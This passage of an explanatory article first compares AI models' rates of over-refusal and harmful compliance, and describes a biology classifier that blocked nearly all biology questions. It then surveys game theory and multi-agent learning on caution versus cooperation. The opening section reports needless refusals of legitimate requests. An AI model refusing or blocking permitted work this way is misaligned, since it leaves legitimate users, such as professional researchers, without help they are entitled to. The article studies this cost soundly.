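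Rates of over-refusal and harmful compliance had almost no correlation across the 21 models (r = −0.03). There may still be a trade-off between them within each model, hidden by differences in how well the models tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The harmful-compliance figures are also less certain than the over-refusal figures, because the two judge models often disagreed about which answers were unsafe.

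Results for newer models show the trade-off more clearly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports both errors with and without a system prompt, the instructions a company places before each conversation. The tests cover 16 sensitive subject areas in seven languages. Each cell in the table gives the figure for the model alone, then the figure with the system prompt of claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service.

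| Model | Helped with harmful requests | Refused harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% / 0.47% | 0% / 0.34% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% / 0.46% | 0.01% / 0.59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% / 1.46% | 0.09% / 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33% / 0.80% | 0.59% / 1.54% |

With the prompt, every model helped with fewer harmful requests and refused more harmless ones. For Fable 5.1, harmful help fell by 4.9 percentage points and needless refusals rose by only 0.3. But harmless requests are presumably far more common in actual use. If one sensitive request in 1,000 were harmful, the prompt would cause about 70 needless refusals for each harmful answer it prevented. That could still be worthwhile if the harm is serious enough.

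In August 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 helped with 1.24% of harmful requests, down from 2.73% for Opus 4. In its tests of Opus 4.5, released later that year, the company measured rates of 0.22% for harmful help and 0.23% for needless refusals. Anthropic revises its tests regularly, so figures from different years are not strictly comparable.

A newer model can be better at refusing harmful requests but worse at answering legitimate ones. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. A model can reduce both errors if it gets better at telling the requests apart. On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 made both errors less often than Sonnet 5. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at handling unsafe requests and avoiding unnecessary refusals. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has also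 trained its models to give as much help as its safety rules allow, so they can give a partial answer instead of refusing outright.

These measurements count every refusal of a harmful request as safe, so they leave out any harm the refusal causes. Fable 5.1's higher rate of harmful help without the system prompt came mostly from questions about illegal drugs. In one test, it declined to name an injection dose but explained how to make an injection safer. Anthropic's deliberately strict grading counted many such answers as failures because of the procedural detail, even when they discouraged drug use. Yet someone who is going to inject anyway may be in more danger after a flat refusal. The over-refusal rate also doesn't reflect how harmful each refusal is, so refusing to explain the symptoms of an overdose counts the same as refusing to write a joke.

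### Falling back to a weaker model

A product's users can also get refusals that don't come from the model. Anthropic ran the tests in the table without its production classifiers, which are separate programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers. Fable 5.1's over-refusal rate of 0% therefore doesn't count harmless requests that a classifier would have blocked. According to the system card, the cybersecurity classifiers will continue to block some harmless uses.

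When the biology classifier for Fable 5 fires, the system falls back to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. The user still gets an answer, so this does less harm than a refusal. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. It knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but it judged that misuse could be catastrophic. It also thought that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. Withholding the model would also have been a fallback, and it would have hurt every user instead of mainly those with biology questions.

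In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the classifier with more detailed rules about harmless uses. In its tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Anthropic says the new version still generally catches harmful requests and research that could be used for good or harm. If it catches them as reliably as the old one did, most of the fallbacks at launch prevented no harm, though the broad classifier allowed an earlier release.

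The remaining harm falls largely on professionals. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, and Anthropic accepts that this makes Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development. It also regards biology and medicine as the area where AI could do the most good. It plans to give vetted researchers separate access, which would let it keep the cautious fallback for people whose intentions it cannot check.

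## Why worst-case play can miss the gains from cooperation

Suppose the partner in the daily choice is a second agent with the same options and payoffs, and that it turns up only if it also plays Joint. In the table, the first agent's payoff comes before the partner's.

| | Partner plays Joint | Partner plays Solo |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays Joint | 10, 10 | 0, 4 |
| Agent plays Solo | 4, 0 | 4, 4 |

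Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. A player's security value is the most it can guarantee itself, whatever the others do. Here it is 4, which Solo guarantees.

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. This game has three: both agents play Joint, both play Solo, or each plays Joint 40% of the time and earns 4 on average. An outcome is Pareto-efficient if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. Joint with Joint is Pareto-efficient, but Solo with Solo is not, since each agent would earn 6 more if both played Joint.

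Two maximin agents both play Solo, though they would do better if both played Joint. Playing Joint doesn't require much trust, because it is the best reply to any partner who plays it more than 40% of the time. Against a partner who chooses by coin toss, Joint yields 5 on average and Solo yields 4. Caution is easier to justify in some other stag hunts. If Solo yielded 6, it would be the best reply to that same partner, although both agents would still prefer to play Joint together.

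The usual performance measures do not capture this loss. Each agent's partner always plays Solo, so Solo is the best policy for the agent's actual environment. Its regret and its cost of caution are therefore both zero, yet both agents earn 6 a day less than they could if they changed together.

More data may not help either. Suppose both agents use SPIBB with a baseline that plays Joint on a random 1% of days. After about 5,000 days, each agent has its 50 trials of Joint, but in each trial there was only a 1% chance that the other agent also played Joint. Each agent now has good evidence that Joint is worth about 0.1 a day, so it switches to Solo for good. That estimate is accurate, but only because the other agent was also playing Joint so rarely.

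Agents that minimise their largest regret do somewhat better. Each plays Joint 60% of the time, as in the original calculation, and earns an average of 5.2 a day.

### Why the prisoner's dilemma is different

In some games, something other than caution prevents cooperation. Suppose an agent that plays Solo while its partner plays Joint can claim part of the partner's work, so that it earns 12 instead of 4. The other payoffs stay the same. Solo is then dominant, meaning that it is the better action whatever the partner does. The agent earns 12 rather than 10 if the partner plays Joint, and 4 rather than 0 otherwise.

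This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which playing Solo is defecting. If the agents play only once, both defect and earn 4 each, although they could have earned 10 each by cooperating. Confidence in the partner doesn't change this, because an agent that is certain its partner will cooperate still gains 2 by defecting. In the stag hunt, the same confidence would lead it to play Joint.

Some decision theorists argue that an agent should cooperate even in a single round if its partner reasons the same way. Their argument depends on a link between the two agents' choices, not on how either agent treats uncertainty.

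### Repeated play and the folk theorem

Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each agent plays Joint until the other plays Solo, then plays Solo forever. With γ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 100. Defecting is worth 12 on the first day and 36 over all later days, or 48 in total, so neither agent gains by it.

This works only if the agents don't know which day will be the last. If both know that the game ends on day 100, they have no reason to cooperate on that day. They then have no reason to cooperate on day 99 either, since both will defect on day 100 anyway, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. Cooperation in the stag hunt doesn't break down this way, because both agents playing Joint is already an equilibrium of the single-day game.

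The folk theorem generalises the argument. If two players are patient enough, almost any pair of average payoffs that the game can produce can result from an equilibrium of the repeated game, as long as each player gets more than its security value. The players follow a schedule that yields those averages. If one departs from it, the other limits that player to its security value from then on, so a patient player does better by keeping to the schedule.

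Some of these equilibria are very poor. In the prisoner's dilemma above, both agents could play Joint every tenth day and Solo on the rest, for an average of 4.6 a day. With γ = 0.9, keeping to this schedule on a Joint day is worth about 49 and defecting is worth 48, so the arrangement is stable.

Other arrangements are unfair. For example, both agents could play Joint on odd days, while on even days only one plays Joint and the other takes advantage of it. The exploited agent would average 5 a day and the other 11, but the exploited agent would still do better than the 4 a day it would get by refusing.

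An infra-Bayesian agent that considers the law "anything may happen" is guaranteed at least its security value in the long run. Kosoy has called this guarantee "disappointing" for repeated games, because nearly every payoff above the security value is also an equilibrium payoff. Two agents satisfy the guarantee whether they earn 4 or 10 a day forever. An agent that knows the rules of the game can also achieve it without learning anything about its partner. Stronger results need a different learning rule, such as the one *Infra-Bayesian haggling* proposes.

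### How learners settle on a poor joint action

Agents can miss the best outcome even when they share every reward and assume nothing about the worst case. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, studied pairs of agents that learn by trial and error. In their climbing game, both agents receive the number in the table:

| | B plays b₀ | B plays b₁ | B plays b₂ |
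|---|---|---|---|
| A plays a₀ | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| A plays a₁ | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| A plays a₂ | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The agents mostly choose the action with the best record but sometimes explore, and they explore less as time goes on. Learning typically proceeds as follows:

1. At first, both choose almost at random. Against a random partner, a₀ averages −6.3, a₁ averages −7.7 and a₂ averages 3.7, so A comes to prefer a₂. B prefers b₂ for the same reason, and they earn 5.
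2. While A keeps playing a₂, B discovers that b₁ yields 6.
3. Once B plays b₁ regularly, A discovers that a₁ yields 7.
4. Neither can now gain by changing alone. To earn 11, both would have to switch at once, and if only one of them tries it, both receive −30.

Some of the learners ignored their partner and recorded only the average reward of their own actions. Others recorded the reward of every combination of actions, so they could learn that a₀ and b₀ together yield 11. This made little difference, because they still judged each action by how their partner had behaved so far. Claus and Boutilier argue that, under suitable conditions, both types almost surely reach an equilibrium, but not necessarily the best one.

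Their penalty game has two equally good outcomes and a safe but poor one:

| | B plays b₀ | B plays b₁ | B plays b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plays a₀ | 10 | 0 | k |
| A plays a₁ | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| A plays a₂ | k | 0 | 10 |

The penalty k is zero or negative. Against a random partner, a₀ and a₂ average (10 + k)/3 and a₁ averages 2/3, so a₁ looks best once k is below −8. In the experiments, a larger penalty made the agents less likely to reach the payoff of 10. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) calls this mistake relative overgeneralisation, where an agent judges an action by its results with a partner who is still exploring.

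An agent that knew the payoffs and applied maximin to its fixed actions would do no better. In the climbing game, a₂ and b₂ have the best worst-case payoff, 0, but together they yield 5, less than the learners' 7. In the penalty game, maximin selects the middle actions, which yield 2.

Newer learning methods have the same problem. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) tested deep reinforcement learning on both games over 25 rounds. In the climbing game, the standard methods earned totals of 150 to 175 out of a possible 275. In the penalty game, they earned the full 250 when there was no penalty, but only 50 when the penalty k was −25 or lower. A method with optimistic updates earned the maximum every time. Researchers still use the climbing game as a test, for instance in *QSIM* (2026).

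Caution is easier to defend in the penalty game than in the climbing game. Suppose k is −100 and both agents know all the payoffs. If each agent tosses a coin to choose between its first and third actions, they match half the time and average −45. If they have no way to agree on one of the two good outcomes, the middle action is sensible. The climbing game has only one best outcome, so two agents that know the payoffs and trust each other can each choose the action that leads to it.

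### The freezing robot

A robot in a crowd also depends on others to make room. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes how robots using existing navigation methods freeze once the crowd gets complex enough, because the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe.

Uncertainty is part of the cause. The further ahead the planner predicts, the more uncertain each person's position becomes, until the areas it must avoid fill the whole space. Slides by Trautman and Patel, *Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory*, explain that better prediction isn't enough, because even a perfect prediction of everyone's path might leave no gap wide enough for the robot.

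Suppose two people are walking towards a robot with 80 cm between them, and the robot needs a metre. If the planner assumes they will walk straight on, the robot has to stop. If it predicts that each of them will move 15 cm aside as the robot approaches, the predicted gap is 1.1 m and the robot can pass.

A robot could also plan as if everyone will get out of its way, but Trautman and Patel warn that this would make it obnoxious and potentially dangerous. Their planner treats the robot as one more member of the crowd and predicts how all its members will adjust to avoid each other.

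In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this idea in a university cafeteria. Over about three months, they completed 488 runs in which a robot had to cross six metres of floor at lunchtime. An operator stayed within a few metres and stopped the robot if it came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding the other. The team counted the stopped runs as unsafe.

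| Planner | Runs | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts where each person is heading, but not how people respond to the robot | 126 | 63% |
| Models mutual avoidance | 89 | 28% |
| Models mutual avoidance and where each person is heading | 108 | 19% |

Modelling mutual avoidance helped more than modelling people's destinations. The planner that didn't model mutual avoidance had trouble finding a safe way through the crowd and tended to creep along the walls, where the robot's steering was too imprecise. A simpler planner drove straight ahead at the highest speed it judged safe. It never had an unsafe run, but it stopped moving when there were more than 0.55 people per square metre.

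The difference in the table is somewhat too large, because the planners that modelled mutual avoidance faced sparser crowds on average. If we apply their failure rates at each density to the crowds that the first planner faced, their overall failure rates rise from 28% to about 42% and from 19% to about 32%. The best planner is then about twice as safe as the first, instead of more than three times as safe. All three planners regularly failed above 0.8 people per square metre. Trautman and colleagues also acknowledge that the operator's presence probably affected how people behaved.

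People don't always cooperate. In *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026) had 80 people, two at a time, build block towers in a tight space while a robot moved among them. Each pair worked with five versions of the robot, which differed only in how it predicted people's movements. One version assumed that people and the robot would avoid each other, and others assumed that people would stand still or keep walking at the same speed.

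The version that assumed cooperation did not improve on the simpler ones. People often didn't cooperate with the robot in return, which hurt performance. Moving more efficiently often meant that the robot made people less comfortable and less efficient. A planner that expects others to make room can therefore be as wrong as one that expects no cooperation.

*Frozone* (2020) avoids the assumption by predicting which pedestrians might box the robot in and steering around that area. In *HiCrowd* (2026), a robot made 20 trips through a crowded science museum, often around ten people at a time, without colliding or freezing. However, a supervisor had to hold its handle whenever it drove itself, so some visitors may have made way for the supervisor.

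### Training against a worst-case partner

Designers can also introduce the worst case during training by pairing an agent with an adversary that earns more reward when the agent earns less. This works well in games where one side's gain is the other's loss, because the adversary finds real weaknesses that the agent can correct. But in cooperative games, the adversary can lower the agent's reward just by refusing to cooperate.

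Suppose the partner in the stag hunt has a third option, Wreck, which leaves both agents with −1 whatever the agent does. A worst-case partner always chooses Wreck. The agent then earns −1 from both Solo and Joint, so it can't learn which is better. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) call this self-sabotage in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, because the partner acts against its own interests in the original game.

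One example comes from Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and serve meals together. One existing method is meant to produce partners with different styles by rewarding them for scoring high with their own kind and low with others. In a small kitchen, its agents scored 240 with their own kind and 1.25 with others. The low score came from agents standing in front of the plate dispenser so that their partner could not serve anything, not from different ways of cooking.

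Lauffer and colleagues require every adversary to be rational, meaning that its policy must be a best reply to some possible partner. Each adversary trains only to maximise its own reward, but a helper program called a manipulator is meant to steer its learning towards behaviour that exposes the other agent's weaknesses. The designers discard the manipulator after training. With this change, the agents in the small kitchen scored 240 with everyone, which suggests that the kitchen allows hardly any truly incompatible styles.

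A rational adversary can still find serious flaws in an agent. One agent scored 240 when paired with a copy of itself, but it assumed that both players would always move around each other clockwise. A partner that went anticlockwise cut the score to 4.6. Going anticlockwise is reasonable, so the agent can learn something useful from the failure.

The team also tested a game in which two players earn a reward by collecting coins of the same colour without seeing where the other is. Ordinary adversarial training produced an agent that earned nothing, because its adversary collected no coins. With the rationality requirement, the agent earned 0.65 in training, and 0.72 and 0.88 against two types of rational adversary. An agent trained only with copies of itself earned 0.98 in training but just 0.16 against one of those adversaries.

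The requirement doesn't solve the stag hunt, however. It rules out Wreck, which is never a best reply, but Solo is the best reply to a partner who plays Solo. A rational adversary can therefore always play Solo, and an agent that prepares for this adversary learns to play Solo too.

*Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) instead limits the adversary to partners that a trained generative model can produce. If that model was trained only on players who usually play Joint, it is unlikely to produce one who never does. The agent's protection then depends on how well those players represent the partners it will meet.

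### Where security strategies do well

In some games, an agent loses little by playing for its security value. *Competitive Safety Analysis* (Tennenholtz, 2011) gives the example of two agents that each send a message over one of two lines. Suppose the fast line is worth 10 and the slow one 8, and each agent gets half the line's value if both choose the same one. An agent that picks the fast line with probability 4/9 averages 6.67 whatever the other does. This equals its payoff in the equilibrium where both agents randomise.

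The equilibrium strategy gives no such protection. An agent using it picks the fast line two thirds of the time, and earns only 6 if the other agent always picks that line. The security strategy therefore has the same expected payoff as the equilibrium without relying on the other agent to play its equilibrium strategy.

Tennenholtz proves a more general result for games with two players and two actions each, in which no action dominates and different actions always yield different payoffs. If a player's security strategy randomises, its security value equals its payoff in some Nash equilibrium. If the security strategy is a single fixed action, the security value can be lower than the equilibrium payoff, though in his example the gap is small (50 against 52).

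A worst-case strategy can match the payoff of one equilibrium and still earn less than it would in another. If the two agents use different lines, which is also an equilibrium, one gets 10 and the other gets 8, both more than the 6.67 that worst-case play guarantees. The agents would need some way to decide who gets the fast line, such as a mediator, which Tennenholtz mentions but leaves outside his analysis.

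With many agents, the security strategy comes closer to what cooperation could achieve. Tennenholtz shows that if the agents on each line share its value equally, and the slow line is worth at least half as much as the fast one, an agent can guarantee itself about 8/9 of its equilibrium payoff. Cooperation could add almost nothing to that equilibrium payoff, because the total value is the same however the agents divide themselves, as long as both lines are in use, and each agent already gets about an equal share of the most the group can earn.

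The guarantee is weaker in a first-price sealed-bid auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. A bidder there can secure at least 1/e (about 37%) of its equilibrium payoff if nobody bids more than the item is worth to them.

These ratios compare the guarantee with the player's lowest equilibrium payoff. By that standard, Solo is a perfect strategy in the stag hunt, because its guarantee of 4 equals the player's payoff in the worst equilibrium.

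## Learning rules that protect a minimum payoff and still cooperate

An agent that always plays Solo in the stag hunt can be sure of 4 a day, but it never finds out whether its partner would have joined it for 10. A better learning rule would earn close to 4 with a hostile partner and close to 10 with a willing one. Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, set three requirements for an agent that plays the same two-player game many times and knows the payoffs:

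- Targeted optimality: against any opponent in a class that the designer chooses, the agent's average payoff is within ε of what the best reply to that opponent would earn.
- Compatibility: against a copy of itself, the agent averages at least its lowest payoff in any Nash equilibrium that no other equilibrium Pareto-dominates, minus ε.
- Safety: against any opponent at all, the agent averages at least its security value, minus ε.

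The designer can make ε as small as they like, but the agent then needs more rounds to meet the requirements.

In the stag hunt, compatibility requires a payoff of nearly 10 a day, because the equilibrium where both agents play Joint is better for both than the other two equilibria. In the prisoner's dilemma it requires only 4, if we count the equilibria of a single round. *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems* (Powers, Shoham and Vu, 2007) fixes this by requiring copies to reach a Pareto-efficient outcome.

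Many earlier rules aimed for low regret, which is the gap between what the agent earned and what the best single action would have earned against the same moves by the partner. That can mislead an agent whose partner reacts to it. A tit-for-tat partner plays Joint on the first day and then copies what the agent did the day before. In the prisoner's dilemma, Solo always looks better against the partner's past moves, but after the first day an agent that always plays Solo earns 4 a day, when it could have earned 10 a day by always playing Joint.

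No agent can do its best against every partner, even if the list of possible partners is short. Suppose one partner in the prisoner's dilemma uses grim trigger, which plays Joint until the other side plays Solo, and then plays Solo forever. Another plays Joint until the agent first plays Joint, and then plays Solo forever. The agent should always play Joint with the first partner, for 10 a day, and always play Solo with the second, for 12. But whichever action it starts with, one of the two partners would then play Solo forever, as in Kosoy's pair of environments with opposite traps. Powers and colleagues therefore measure the agent only against what it can still achieve after an initial period of experiment.

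An opponent can also exploit an agent that is known to protect a minimum payoff. In the game of Chicken, each player chooses Dare or Yield. If one dares and the other yields, the one who dares gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both yield, they get 2 each, and if both dare, they get nothing. A player can guarantee at least 1 by yielding. An opponent who knows that the agent will protect this minimum can play Dare every time and collect 4. Powers and colleagues conclude that two algorithms that both satisfy the safety requirement can never be best replies to each other in this game.

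Powers and Shoham's algorithm starts as a bully, committing to the strategy with the highest payoff if the opponent gives in. It then switches to a best reply if the opponent seems to choose its actions with fixed probabilities, or if bullying has failed. Whenever its average payoff drops too far below the security value, it plays maximin for a while. In tests on a large collection of games, it earned more than its rivals against every opponent except itself. When it was the opponent, a pure bully earned more, because the algorithm always gave in to the bully.

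The 2007 version recognises copies of itself by a signal, in which each player repeats one action for a fixed number of rounds and then another. If each part lasts ten rounds, a partner who chooses between two actions by coin toss has about a one in a million chance of giving the same signal. Copies then coordinate on an efficient joint plan. If the partner is unrecognised and doesn't follow a fixed distribution, the rule plays its maximin strategy.

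### M-Qubed: optimism with a limit on losses

An agent often doesn't know its partner's payoffs, so it can't tell a stag hunt from a contest. Crandall and Goodrich (2011), in *Learning to compete, coordinate, and cooperate in repeated games using reinforcement learning*, designed an algorithm for this case called M-Qubed. It bases each choice on what both players did in the previous round, and it works as follows:

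1. For each situation and action, start with the highest long-run reward the game could yield. In the stag hunt with γ = 0.9, this is 100.
2. Take the action with the highest estimate. If no estimate is above the long-run value of maximin play, use the maximin strategy instead.
3. After each round, move the estimate for that action slightly towards the reward received plus γ times the estimated value of the new situation.
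4. Keep track of the accumulated loss L, the amount by which total earnings fall short of the security value. With probability (L/tolerance)¹⁰, ignore the estimates and play cautiously. If L ever reaches the tolerance, play maximin forever.

Because of the tenth power, the agent rarely overrides its estimates until it nears the tolerance. It overrides them 0.1% of the time at half the tolerance and 35% of the time at 90% of the tolerance.

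In the stag hunt, each day the agent plays Joint and its partner doesn't adds 4 to the loss. With a tolerance of 400, the agent can have 100 such days before it must play Solo permanently. Over 10,000 days it still averages at least 3.96 a day, whatever its partner does. Crandall and Goodrich prove that the agent's long-run average is never below the security value in any such game.

The high starting estimates keep the agent from dropping Joint after a few early failures, the way the learners in the climbing game dropped their best action. Crandall and Goodrich paired M-Qubed with itself in ten games and compared its earnings with the Nash bargaining solution, which is the outcome with the largest product of the two players' gains over their security values. (In the prisoner's dilemma here, that is Joint with Joint, where the product is 6 × 6.) M-Qubed earned about as much as this solution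 in nine of the games, including a stag hunt. Four other learners did worse on average, and in the stag hunt they drifted to the safe action. Of the M-Qubed variants tested, the one without the high starting estimates did worst. The tenth game required the players to take turns, which M-Qubed learned only when it could remember more than one round.

M-Qubed also competed in tournaments with 16 other learning algorithms. Each pair played 300,000 rounds of each of 12 games, with payoffs between 0 and 1. In a second, evolutionary contest, algorithms that earned more made up a larger share of the next generation.

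| Game | M-Qubed's average payoff | Rank of 17 | Highest average | M-Qubed's share after 1,000 generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 0.620 | 3 | 0.679 | 33.4% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.301 | 1 | 0.301 | 1.4% |
| Coordination game | 0.666 | 11 | 0.938 | 0% |
| Battle of the sexes | 0.800 | 10 | 0.941 | 0% |
| Rock, paper, scissors | 0.600 | 1 | 0.600 | 34.8% |
| All 12 games | 0.616 | 1 | 0.616 | 34.2% |

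M-Qubed came first overall, but its win in the prisoner's dilemma is little evidence of cooperation. Its average payoff in that game was closer to the 0.2 for mutual defection than to the 0.6 for mutual cooperation. M-Qubed did worst in the coordination game and battle of the sexes, where both players benefit from coordinating but prefer different outcomes. Crandall and Goodrich explain that algorithms that kept playing for their preferred outcome did better in these games.

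The tolerance also has a drawback. Against an opponent who knew its strategy in rock, paper, scissors, M-Qubed at first earned almost nothing and needed about 3,500 rounds to raise its average payoff to the security value. In an evolutionary contest of random zero-sum games, it did well while there were weak opponents to exploit. After they died out, its small losses to strong opponents drove its share of the population to zero.

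### Infra-Bayesian haggling

Optimism can also drive an infra-Bayesian agent. In the procedure that *Infra-Bayesian haggling* describes, the agent has a finite list of hypotheses about its partner, each with a prior weight:

1. Keep the hypotheses that are consistent with everything so far.
2. Among these, find the ones that promise the highest payoff.
3. Draw one of them at random according to the prior weights.
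4. Work out the best policy if that hypothesis is true.
5. Follow this policy until an observation falsifies the hypothesis, then go back to step 1.

Each hypothesis is a small machine that lists the partner's possible next moves without assigning them probabilities, and it has a value in the sense used earlier for laws. The agent's set of hypotheses always includes "anything may happen", which no observation can falsify, so the agent never runs out of hypotheses. The value of "anything may happen" is 4 a day in both the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma.

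The stag hunt is easy if both agents' lists of hypotheses include "the partner always plays Joint". No hypothesis can predict more than 10 a day, and an agent must play Joint every day to get the full 10 each day. Both agents therefore play Joint from the start.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent begins by hoping to exploit the other:

- At first, both assume that the partner will play Joint whatever they do, which promises 12 a day. Both play Solo, and both hypotheses fail on the first day.
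- Each then tries less ambitious hypotheses, such as "the partner always plays Joint if I do so every other day", which promises 11. These fail too if both agents demand 11, because when one averages 11 the other can average at most 5.
- The demands keep falling until some schedule can satisfy both, such as Joint every day for 10 each.

If one agent has fewer ambitious hypotheses, its demand falls faster, and the two might settle on 11 and 5 instead.

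Agents with compatible demands must also start to cooperate at the same time. The proposal relies on "password" hypotheses, such as "once I have played Solo, Solo, Joint, the partner will play Joint for as long as I do". If only one agent has finished its password, the other's next action will probably falsify the first agent's hypothesis. With enough passwords of different lengths, two agents should eventually finish one at the same time, but this is an informal argument about chance, not a proof.

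A patient agent's payoff provably approaches at least the value of any true hypothesis on its list. A true hypothesis always survives step 1, so the agent tries a different one only if it predicts at least as high a payoff. Until that hypothesis fails, the partner behaves as it predicts, so the agent earns roughly the predicted payoff. Each false hypothesis can therefore reduce the agent's payoff by only a limited amount. Because the list is finite, the total loss is also limited, and it matters less as the agent gives more weight to the future.

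The claim about cooperation is only a conjecture, and Kosoy, who supervised the work, wrote in a review that "there is not even a rigorous conjecture at present". It predicts that two such agents end up either close to a Pareto-efficient outcome or with one playing its minimax strategy and the other playing a best reply. The second result is likely when one agent is much less ambitious. Its demand soon drops to 4, and it may then adopt the hypothesis "anything may happen", which nothing can falsify, and play Solo forever. Its partner's best reply is also Solo, so both earn 4.

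The proof also requires every hypothesis to be resettable, meaning that the agent can always return to the hypothesis's starting state. This rules out traps, such as a grim-trigger partner. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent opens with Solo, so with this partner it gets 4 a day from the second day on, when it could have had 10.

Random behaviour causes another problem. If the partner in the original daily choice shows up at random, nine days in ten, every hypothesis that predicts regular attendance will eventually fail. The agent is left with the hypothesis that anything may happen, so it plays Solo for 4 a day, although Joint is worth 9. Extending the method to hypotheses with probabilities is a goal for future work and would need a statistical test for when to reject one.

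With three players, haggling can stop at an inefficient outcome even if everyone is equally ambitious. Suppose Alice and Bob can guarantee themselves 5 each without Charlie, who then gets nothing. If all three cooperate, Alice and Bob get 6 each and Charlie gets 3. While everyone demands 6, Charlie rejects the three-way deal because it gives him only 3. Once the demands fall to 5, Alice and Bob take their own deal and stop haggling, even though all three could have done better. *Infra-Bayesian haggling* has a similar example.

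### Risking only what the opponent has given away

In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss, so there is nothing to cooperate on, but an agent can still earn more than its security value by exploiting its opponent's mistakes. To do so, it has to leave its safe strategy, and the opponent could then exploit it. In *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) studied how an agent can exploit mistakes and still expect at least its security value, by risking only what it has already gained from them.

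Suppose a win in rock, paper, scissors is worth 1 and a loss −1. The opponent can also fumble, which gives the agent 1 whatever it plays. The agent can secure an average of 0 by playing each move with equal probability. After one fumble, it has 1 to risk. If the opponent seems to favour rock, the agent can play paper. At worst, it loses 1 to scissors and is back at 0. If the opponent plays rock, the agent wins and has 2 to risk.

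Lucky wins don't count towards this budget. Suppose the agent plays one round at random and, only if it wins, plays paper in the next. An opponent who expects this will answer with scissors. The agent's total is then 0 after a win, and averages 0 after a draw and −1 after a loss, so it loses a third of a point on average.

Some games offer no such gifts. In matching pennies, the agent wins 1 if both players show the same side of a coin and loses 1 otherwise. If it chooses its side by a fair coin toss, it averages 0 whatever the opponent does, so its budget never grows. Any attempt to exploit the opponent therefore risks an average below 0. If the agent believes the opponent will show heads, it can show heads with probability (1 + λ)/2, where λ is between 0 and 1. It then earns λ on average if the belief is right and −λ if the opponent always shows tails. A best reply would earn 1 in either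 case, so the agent falls short by 1 − λ in the first case and 1 + λ in the second. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) proves that no strategy can improve on this trade-off.

The same budget rule would be too cautious in the stag hunt. Solo yields exactly 4 whatever the partner does, so the agent never gets anything extra to risk on Joint. In the prisoner's dilemma, a partner who plays Joint while the agent plays Solo gives it 8 above its security value, enough to risk two days of Joint. But if both agents wait for that extra payoff, neither will ever play Joint. M-Qubed avoids this because its tolerance lets it take risks before it has gained anything.

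In large games such as poker, nobody can compute the exact equilibrium that the original guarantee requires. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, set the protected minimum at the worst-case payoff of the agent's own approximate strategy instead of the value of the game. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) also treats the traditional standard as too strict, and requires only that adapting to an opponent not make the agent easier to exploit. For games small enough to solve exactly, *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) computes the worst case of each proposed exploit before the agent uses it.

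Experiments also suggest that the strict budget can be smaller than necessary. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017) studies programs that recalculate their strategy for parts of a game during play. One gift may apply to several parts, and the proof requires the total extra risk across them to be no larger than that gift. In most of the games tested, larger allowances made the program harder to exploit, because an opponent was unlikely to use up the whole gift in every part. In one game, the best allowance was about 1,000 times the proven limit, but at 100,000 times the limit the program did worse than if it had ignored gifts.

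*Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) proposes a compromise that doesn't depend on past gifts. The agent assumes that its opponent is rational with some fixed probability and otherwise minimizes the agent's payoff. In the stag hunt, if a rational partner would play Joint, the agent should also play Joint when the probability that its partner is rational is above 0.4. But both agents playing Solo is still an equilibrium, so the rule alone doesn't get two cautious agents to cooperate.

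### Programs that renegotiate

Two agents can also protect themselves by agreeing in advance on what to do if their strategies clash. For example, two countries that would otherwise go to war over a territory could hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of getting it as war would. Both avoid the damage of fighting, and neither needs to know who would have won. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer call such a change a safe Pareto improvement, because it leaves nobody worse off however the original conflict would have gone. They developed the idea for people who can't assign probabilities to how their representatives will act (Knightian uncertainty).

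In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) ask whether agents with ordinary probabilistic beliefs would accept such changes. In their example, two AI assistants try to schedule a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first assistant's user and 1 to the second's, slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both users get 0. This can easily happen if each assistant expects the other to give in.

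The assistants are programs that can read each other's code. Each has a default strategy and a renegotiation procedure:

1. If the other program doesn't renegotiate, play the default.
2. Otherwise, work out what the two defaults would lead to.
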